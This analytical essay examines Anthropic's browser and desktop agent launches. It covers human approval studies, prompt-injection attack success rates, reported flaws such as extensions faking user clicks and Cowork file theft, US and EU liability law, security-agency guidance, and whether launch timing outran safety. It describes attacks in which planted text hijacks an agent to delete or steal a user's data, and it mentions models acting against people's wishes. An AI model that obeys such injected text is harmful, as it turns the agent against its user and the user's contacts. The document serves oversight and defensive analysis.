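In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands when asked for permission. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. They rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

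The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, which would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might be more careful. The study also covered dangerous programming commands, not prompt injections in a browser, where a question such as "Send this file to this address?" is easier to judge than a line of code. Even so, the testers missed about 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which is a very poor result for a safeguard.

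Approval may work better when Claude asks users to approve a whole plan rather than an individual request. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read plans before answering. A plan can still hide an attack, as in Zenity's attack on Google Drive. An approval prompt is also useless when another extension can click the button, as LayerX and Weizman showed.

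Many people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted Claude more often.

Clicking "approve" is weak evidence that the user understood and accepted a risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that automatic approval is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It is an improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

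### Matching protection to the user

Anthropic concluded that an agent needs stronger isolation when its user is less able to oversee it. A programmer can often tell what a command will do, but an office worker usually can't. Anthropic argues that if approving an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks, a fixed limit should always be on. It therefore built Cowork to run code inside a virtual machine.

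The principle is sound, but Anthropic has applied it unevenly. The virtual machine does not cover connected mailboxes or the user's browser. Anthropic tells users to be "especially cautious" with computer use, yet the consumer version runs without a virtual machine.

Auto mode narrows this gap because it does not depend on the user's attention or expertise, but it is not the kind of fixed limit that Anthropic recommends for people who can't judge the agent's actions.

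### Do users have a real alternative?

Consumers can refuse to use an agent, and most people still lose little by refusing. They can also approve actions by hand or give Claude a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts, as Anthropic recommends. The separate profile greatly reduces what an attacker can reach, but it removes many of the logins that make a browser agent useful.

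Employees may have less choice. The healthcare company Garner Health made auto mode in Claude Code the default for all 550 of its employees. An employer may well choose safer settings than its staff would, and administrators can restrict Claude in Chrome to approved websites. But the employer is then the one accepting the risk, even if an attack also exposes an employee's private messages.

The product can also change after a user has agreed to it. The first users of the Chrome extension accepted a product that by default asked before high-risk actions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change may make users safer, since auto mode probably catches more attacks than tired users do, but it is not the arrangement they accepted.

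Anthropic is also merging Cowork with ordinary chat. In the combined version, the user types a request and Claude decides whether to give a quick answer or carry out a longer task. Users still choose which folders and services to connect, but they no longer open an agent separately, which was a natural moment to think about the risk.

### People who never agreed

Anthropic warns users that Claude takes screenshots and can see private information on the screen "belonging to you or others", but the others get no such warning. Someone who emails a friend, a doctor or a lawyer can't tell whether an agent will read the message, and has no way to refuse.

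People already accept some risk when they send an email, since the recipient might have a weak password or forward the message to a stranger. As agents become common, senders may also come to expect that recipients use them. But senders would expect this because companies released agents and recipients used them, not because senders agreed to the risk.

Even fully informed users may accept too much risk if other people bear part of the loss. Suppose an agent saves its user $30 worth of time a year, and attackers hijack it once every 50 years. Each hijack costs the user $1,000 and the user's contacts $4,000. The user's expected loss is $20 a year, so the agent seems worth having. But the expected loss to everyone is $100 a year, more than three times the benefit. This problem is real for any agent that reads a mailbox. Better warnings would not solve it, because using the agent is a sensible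 decision for the user. Limits on what the agent can read or send would protect both the user and the contacts.

### When a warning does not excuse a design

US product-liability law treats a product's design and its warnings separately. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), published by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, has influenced many state courts. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product generally has to do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

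The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule to the tyre maker Uniroyal Goodrich in 1998. A mechanic ignored a prominent warning label and tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel. The tyre exploded and injured him. The court upheld his award because the jury had evidence of a safer design that competitors already used.

A similar argument would be strongest against the extension flaws. If Manifold Security was right that one line of code would have stopped the faked clicks, a safer design was available and easy to add, and a general warning about prompt injection would be a poor excuse for leaving that line out.

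For prompt injection itself, the injured person would have to identify a reasonable design that would have reduced the risk, even if it did not stop every attack. They might point to the safeguards Anthropic introduced in November 2025, which stopped far more attacks than those at the August launch. Anthropic could reply that it had not yet developed them in August. The dispute would then be about what was feasible at the time, and whether a version with less access to the user's accounts would have been a reasonable alternative.

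It is unclear how far product-liability law applies to AI agents. State rules differ, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI, treating its app as a product insofar as the claim concerned the app's design. Product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage. Someone who lost only money or private messages might have to rely on contract, negligence or privacy law instead.

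### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes clear that software counts as a product, whether the user installs it or reaches it through the cloud, so the directive can apply to both a browser extension and a hosted model. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

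Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take warnings and instructions into account, but according to the directive's preamble, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. A company can't exclude this liability by contract or reduce it just because an attacker contributed to the damage, although a court may reduce a victim's compensation if the victim was also at fault.

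Companies can sometimes defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, since developers have known about it for years and have published their own failure rates.

The directive is limited mainly by the kinds of damage it covers. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for professional purposes. In one of Anthropic's tests in 2025, a malicious email got Claude to delete a user's messages. If this happened to someone's personal mailbox and they could not recover the messages for free, they might have a claim. If the attacker only copied the messages, the directive would probably not help, because it leaves data leaks to privacy law. It also does not cover purely financial losses. Many of the thefts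 researchers have demonstrated would therefore fall outside it.

### Does prompt injection count as a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, products that manufacturers put on the market must be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Products placed on the market before that date must meet the requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.

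According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's final guidance, the act covers software that people install on their own devices, including browser extensions. It excludes web applications that people use only through a browser, unless they support the functions of a covered product. Claude's Chrome extension and desktop app therefore appear to be covered, but a version of Claude used only on a website may not be.

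The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act can cover a hosted model as part of an installed product. The act covers remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. Claude's extension can't work without the model on Anthropic's servers, so the act probably covers that model. If another company built an extension using Claude through Anthropic's API, the model would probably not count as that company's remote processing, but the company would still have to secure the extension it sold.

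It is unsettled whether a general weakness such as prompt injection counts as a "known exploitable vulnerability". The definitions are broad enough to include it. A vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. Anthropic knows about prompt injection, and in demonstrations outsiders have used it to take over accounts.

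But if every such weakness counted, companies might be unable to sell any of today's browser agents in the EU, even if attacks rarely succeeded. The act could be read less strictly, because the ban applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment and "where applicable", and the act's general standard is a level of security appropriate to the risks. An authority might decide that an agent meets this standard if attacks almost never work and can do little damage. The attack success rate would then matter legally, because it would help show whether an attacker could use the weakness effectively. No authority or court has had to decide this, since this part of the act does not apply yet.

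Specific flaws are easier to classify. An extension that treats a program's click as a person's has an identifiable flaw, and its manufacturer knows about the flaw once a researcher has reported it. A company that released such an extension after December 2027 without fixing the flaw would find the release much harder to defend.

The act also limits what a company can achieve with warnings. Manufacturers must tell users about known circumstances that could create significant security risks, but they must also make the product secure. A product's intended purpose includes the uses its manufacturer advertises, so a company that promotes an agent for answering email can't easily exclude email from that purpose with a warning on a help page.

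Calling a product a beta would not avoid the requirements either. Companies may release unfinished software that does not comply, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible notice saying so. The 1,000-user trial of Claude for Chrome might have fitted this exception, but a beta open to every paying customer for months and promoted for everyday work would fit it less well.

One part of the act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with the first report due within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on their own accounts does not count.

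The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities also depends on whether prompt injection counts as one vulnerability or many, which is uncertain. According to Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers don't have to report a vulnerability if they knew before 11 September that attackers were exploiting it. If prompt injection is a single vulnerability, a company that knew of real attacks before that date might not have to report new ones unless they caused a severe incident. If each new attack method exposes a separate vulnerability, the company might have to report many.

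### What security agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does not expect warnings or filters to solve prompt injection. Writing for the centre in December 2025, David C said that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and told organisations to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it. He wants developers to limit what the system can do, and to log its activity because an attacker's failed attempts may give an early warning.

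He also recommended a rule that came from a discussion between Willison and another developer. When a model reads text, its permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the company would allow that stranger to do. This would protect the user and the user's contacts without requiring either to notice an attack. But it would also stop an email agent from doing much of what people want, such as reading a stranger's enquiry and then looking through private files for the answer.

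David C fears a wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection. He compared this with SQL injection, which became widespread because developers put databases behind many websites before they had learned to protect them. Safer defaults became normal only after about a decade of break-ins.

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It says organisations should start agents with limited access and expand it only as continued testing supports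 it. It gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permissions.

The agencies also want a person to approve any action that is high-impact or hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. This is more realistic than asking people to approve everything. Anthropic's study suggests that a reviewer who has already answered 50 requests will miss almost every dangerous one, so approval is more likely to work if requests are rare. Claude's current default partly follows this advice. Claude still prompts the user before buying something, but a classifier can approve an ordinary message, even though the message's risk depends on who receives it and what it contains.

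The guidance is not binding, and the six agencies wrote it for governments and businesses, not for people who install a browser extension at home. But companies sell these products for riskier uses than the guidance recommends. A personal mailbox usually contains sensitive information, so an agent that reads one is already outside the recommended low-risk use.

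## Did commercial timing override safety in these launches?

A fair comparison for Anthropic is a company that weighs how much an agent helps people against how much it could harm them, and ignores its own revenue and its rivals' launch dates. The charge against Anthropic is instead that it would have released these agents later, or in a different form, if it had considered only safety. Because an agent is safest when nobody can use it, that is true of almost any product.

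Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to consider more than profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. Revenue may therefore legitimately influence a launch. The dispute is about whether revenue outweighed the interests of users whose agents attackers could hijack.

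Some critics object to more than the timing. Willison expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed", which would make any release too early.

The evidence that commercial timing overrode safety is strongest for Cowork and weakest for the first browser pilot. If commercial timing had taken priority, Anthropic would have widened access when rivals launched or when it had a new model to promote, even if its safeguards had not improved, and it would have released products with flaws it knew how to fix. If safety had taken priority, Anthropic would have widened access after test results improved, delayed launches because of known flaws, and given up some valuable business.

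### Anthropic's launch dates and its rivals'

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Developers |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan |
| July 2025 | Perplexity's Comet browser | Subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, and people it invited |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Paying subscribers |
| August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude for Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers |
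| October 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas browser | Anyone with a Mac, but the agent only for paying subscribers |
| November 2025 | Claude for Chrome, beta | All Max subscribers |
| December 2025 | Claude for Chrome, beta | All paying subscribers |
| December 2025 | Google's agent in Chrome | Still in preview |

Anthropic released computer use before these rivals did. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new AI model can control your computer* quoted the company's claim to have the "first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta". Anthropic therefore can't defend the October 2024 release by saying that other leading companies already offered the same thing. OpenAI released Operator three months later. It had probably started work before Anthropic's launch, but the launch may have given it a reason to hurry.

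Customer demand does not explain the October 2024 launch date well either. Claude failed about six in seven tasks on the OSWorld benchmark, although it scored almost twice as high as the next-best model, and Anthropic told developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Anthropic said it wanted to start on the safety problems while the agent was weak. The commercial explanation is that it wanted to be first, and both could be true.

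The Stack also reported that the US and UK AI safety institutes had tested the new models before release, a step that a company interested only in speed might have skipped. However, Anthropic had already built its own sets of test attacks and could have published an attack success rate with little delay, but it waited until February 2025 to do so.

By August 2025 Anthropic was no longer first. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) named Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge as direct competitors. That list may overstate how developed the market was, since Google's agent features in Chrome were still in preview four months later. Comet was a close match because its agent worked in the user's own browser.

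Anthropic opened its extension to all Max subscribers about five weeks after OpenAI released Atlas, and to every paid plan less than two months after the release. Commercial pressure would explain this timing, but so would progress on safety, because in November Anthropic also had a new model, Opus 4.5, and much better safeguards. Knowing whether Anthropic scheduled the expansion before it saw the test results would help distinguish the two explanations, but Anthropic has not said.

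### Does competition justify an early release?

When Anthropic launched the Chrome pilot, it called browser agents "inevitable" and said that the work of making them safe was "especially urgent" because some were already emerging. It said this work would let it better protect Claude users and share what it learned with developers building browser agents on its API.

This is a good reason to do the research quickly but a weaker one to release a product, since Anthropic could have tested the extension with employees and paid red-teamers and shared the results. Anthropic also created some of the urgency itself, because it had been selling developers the ability to build such agents for ten months.

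A better competitive argument is that some people will use a browser agent anyway, and they are safer with a well-defended one. Whether a release reduces harm then depends on where its users come from. Suppose every agent encounters the same number of attacks. Let *a* be the attack success rate for the new agent, *r* the rate for a rival's agent, and *s* the share of the new agent's users who would otherwise have used the rival's. The others would have used no agent at all. The release reduces the total number of successful attacks only if

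s > a ÷ r

If the rival's agent fails twice as often, releasing the new agent reduces total failures only if more than half of its users would otherwise have used the rival's. If both fail equally often, the release can't reduce the total, and will increase it if it attracts anyone who would not otherwise have used an agent.

In August 2025 nobody could make this calculation for Claude for Chrome, because its competitors had published no comparable rates. OpenAI's reported 20% for Operator came from a different test and covered the model without its monitor. The 1,000-user Claude for Chrome pilot was also too small to draw many people away from less safe products.

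The argument was stronger by 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the companies' browser agents also differed by a factor of ten, releasing Claude's would reduce hijacks as long as more than one in ten of its users would otherwise have chosen OpenAI's. The benchmark did not test those browser agents, so the real ratio could be quite different. It also did not cover flaws in the extension itself, such as the one that let other extensions fake a user's click.

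The argument also holds only if a release does not make rivals move faster. If each company treats the others' products as a reason to hurry, they may all release agents sooner than any of them would have alone. Anthropic could point to existing products in August 2025, but it had helped start the competition by releasing computer use.

### Where Anthropic held back

The 1,000-user pilot is hard to explain as an attempt to make money quickly. The participants were already subscribers, and at $200 a month they would have paid Anthropic at most $200,000 a month in total. Anthropic also asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and did not have "safety-critical or otherwise sensitive" setups. With rivals already on the market, a company that cared only about timing would probably have opened the extension to every Max subscriber at once.

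The pilot still had commercial value. eWeek described it as a cautious step into the "AI browser wars". A thousand users were enough to show customers and investors that Anthropic had a browser agent.

Anthropic then waited a year before it declared the extension generally available. In the pilot announcement, it had said that some vulnerabilities "remain to be fixed" before that could happen. However, the beta opened to every paying subscriber in less than four months, so it was widely available for most of that year. Anthropic held back autonomy for longer, announcing only at general availability in August 2026 that a classifier could approve actions in place of the user. By then, the safeguards had stopped nearly all the attacks in its browser tests.

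In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release the model Claude Mythos Preview generally because its "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong, was too great. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Glasswing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme in June, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also said that many other companies might have models of this class within six to twelve months, and might release them without similar safeguards.

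Anthropic limited sales of its most capable model even though it expected its lead to be short, which is good evidence against the claim that commercial timing always overrides safety. The restriction could also benefit Anthropic commercially, since selling access to large organisations can be profitable and a model too dangerous to release attracts publicity.

But Anthropic seems to have based its decision to withhold Mythos Preview more on what people might do with the model than on what a hijacker might do to its users. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview was much harder to hijack through prompt injection in the browser than its successor, Mythos 5. Yet by August Anthropic was offering the public Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Releasing Fable 5 was not necessarily careless, since its hijacking rate with all safeguards on was only 0.3%.

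Anthropic expects that wider release of models with similar abilities will become appropriate as safeguards mature and defenders secure critical systems. It did not say how anyone would know when those conditions had been met.

Anthropic has also given up business for reasons other than security. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's dispute with the US government, which began when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or decide against purchases. The company will evidently give up business for some principles, but this one limits what customers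 may do with Claude and does not protect them from attackers.

### Where Anthropic went ahead

In August 2025 Anthropic said it would expand access gradually as it developed stronger safety measures and gained confidence. Three weeks later it opened the extension to ten times as many users and gave it more autonomy without publishing a new attack success rate, so outsiders had no evidence that protection had improved. The trial was still small, and Anthropic may have had encouraging unpublished results.

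The November expansion fits the safety reading much better. The new safeguards had sharply cut the attack success rate for all four models tested, and Anthropic said such improvements had informed its decision. It also wrote that a rate of 1% still represented "meaningful risk", and all four models were still above that. A company can consistently release a product that carries a meaningful risk if the benefits are large enough, but Anthropic did not explain why 1.4% was acceptable for all Max subscribers.

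A bigger problem is that the test behind the decision used an automated attacker, which succeeded 1.4% of the time. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that human security researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. Attacks from professional red-teamers later succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same model and safeguards. Anthropic could not have known that number in November, but it had reason to expect that skilled people would do better. A more cautious company would have measured the difference before it expanded the beta.

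Anthropic opened the extension to all paid plans, including those for organisations, 24 days later. In August, eWeek had quoted the analyst Neil Shah, who said that AI extensions used in businesses must be "enterprise-grade, task-specific, and governed by strict guardrails". Anthropic let administrators block the extension or restrict it to approved sites, which meets part of that standard, but the extension is not task-specific because it can attempt almost any task on any permitted site.

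Cowork is the clearest case of a launch that Anthropic should have handled differently. It launched with the file-theft flaw that Rehberger had reported eleven weeks earlier and that Anthropic could have fixed without solving prompt injection. PromptArmor publicly demonstrated the attack on 14 January 2026. Anthropic extended Cowork to Pro subscribers two days later and to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January.

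Anthropic has not published the date of the fix. If it came within two days, the later expansions were reasonable. If it came after 23 January, Anthropic gave Cowork to many more people while instructions for stealing their files were public, which would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

This still doesn't prove that Anthropic knowingly put the launch date ahead of safety, since the team that built Cowork may not have known about the earlier report. But a tight schedule leaves less time to look for such reports, so commercial pressure can make a product less safe even when nobody decides to accept a known flaw.

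### The cost of not deploying

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that as agents become more useful, "the cost of not deploying grows" until the balance favours adoption. The argument is sound in principle, because a cure for a serious disease can justify side effects that a cough remedy could not, though critics can read it as an admission that safety standards fall as products become more valuable.

Whether the balance between benefit and risk moves towards adopting agents depends on how fast the benefit, the chance of a hijack and the damage from a hijack change. Suppose an agent saves its user $100 worth of time a year and has a 1% annual chance of a hijack that costs $5,000. The expected loss is $50, half the benefit. If a more capable agent doubles both the benefit and the possible damage, and the chance of a hijack stays the same, the expected loss is still half the benefit. The balance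 moves towards adoption only if hijacks become less likely or the benefit grows faster than the damage.

Anthropic says that hijacks and other failures have become less likely, and its test results mostly support this, but it also says that the possible damage keeps growing. Its conclusion therefore depends on its condition that "products can be made safe", and it does not define "safe".

The word "cost" also covers both the time a user loses without an agent and the sale Anthropic loses. A company that judges these losses itself may unknowingly give its own too much weight. Anthropic's developers are also unusually good at judging an agent's work, so the productivity gains the company describes in its own offices may overstate the benefit to ordinary customers, who face the same risks.

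### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's securities filing gives an idea of the commercial stakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, and noted that it had struggled against OpenAI and others that quarter. He calculated that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

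On those figures, Anthropic could easily have afforded to delay a browser extension for a few months in 2026. But Mowshowitz also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It needs to keep growing quickly to pay for them. These figures don't show how much financial pressure Anthropic was under in 2025, when it launched the pilot.

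Agents for office work are one way for Anthropic to grow. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reported from the filing that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, while Enterprise users who do not write code average less than $75 a month. Cowork and the Chrome extension are aimed largely at people who do not program, so Anthropic has an obvious reason to want more people using them. The figures do not separate out revenue from either product, and having this motive does not show that it changed a launch date.

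Anthropic has also warned investors, in general terms, that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies list many unlikely events in investor filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an admission that this happened in past launches. It does show that Anthropic considers it possible.

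About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to Nolan. The AI dangers she quotes include models that act against people's wishes and criminals who use Claude to write malware or attack infrastructure. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These dangers are much larger than a stolen email inbox, but they differ from the risk that a stranger turns a customer's agent against the customer.

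Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down to investors both the danger of AI and its own "willingness to pay real costs for safety" so that it would sound like a normal company. He also concluded that Anthropic will not slow the development of the most powerful models on its own, because it considers most such measures useful only if the whole industry adopts them. This reasoning extends the competition argument beyond browsers.

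The State of AI says of the filing, "The candor that has been free is about to acquire a price." A frank warning in a blog post does a company little harm and may win customers' trust, but when the same warning appears in a securities filing, lawyers can use it against the company. Anthropic's early warnings about its agents are therefore weaker evidence that it put safety first than a delayed launch or a lost contract would be.

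Anthropic had no public shareholders during the launches of 2024 to 2026, so they can't explain those launches. They will also have limited power after the sale. According to the filing, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally choose a majority of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If Anthropic releases an agent too early in future, the people responsible will have had the power to delay it.

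### The missing release threshold

Anthropic wanted to get the success rates of attacks on Claude for Chrome "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it named no number. A drop from 11.2% to 1.4% fits that description, and a drop to 4% might too, so Anthropic could have said it had kept its word after almost any large improvement.

The choice of limit would have determined which models qualified. A limit of 5% would have allowed all four models that Anthropic tested with the November safeguards, a limit of 2% would have excluded only Haiku 4.5, at 2.4%, and a limit of 1%, the rate that Anthropic itself called a meaningful risk, would have excluded all four. Because Anthropic had not chosen a limit beforehand, nobody outside the company can tell whether the November results met its standard or it set the standard after seeing them.

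Anthropic did not name a threshold when it made the extension generally available either. It said its defences "give us the confidence" to do so and published rates of zero to 0.3%. Those are excellent results on a difficult test, and most plausible thresholds would have allowed the release. But Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it would restrict the extension again if the rate later rose. That matters because resistance does not always improve, as with Opus 4.8 in programming.

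Companies have reasonable grounds for not committing to a numerical limit, because tests of prompt injection go out of date quickly and a company that commits to a number may end up training its models to pass one test. Anthropic has already retired the test it first developed for the pilot, so a limit tied to that test would now be meaningless.

Anthropic could have committed to a procedure instead. For example, it could have kept the extension in a small trial until professional red-teamers had spent a month attacking the current safeguards, with fewer than 1% of attempts succeeding and no known fixable flaw still open. This rule would stay the same even as the attacks changed. If red-teamers had found similar attacks in November 2025, the 16.7% result would have kept the extension in its trial. The rule would also have delayed Cowork until Anthropic closed the file-theft route.

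Anthropic uses its AI Safety Levels to set conditions in advance for catastrophic dangers. Deciding whether a model has reached a level takes judgement, but outsiders can at least compare the decision with a rule Anthropic wrote beforehand. Anthropic has not published a similar rule limiting how easily a stranger can hijack a customer's agent.
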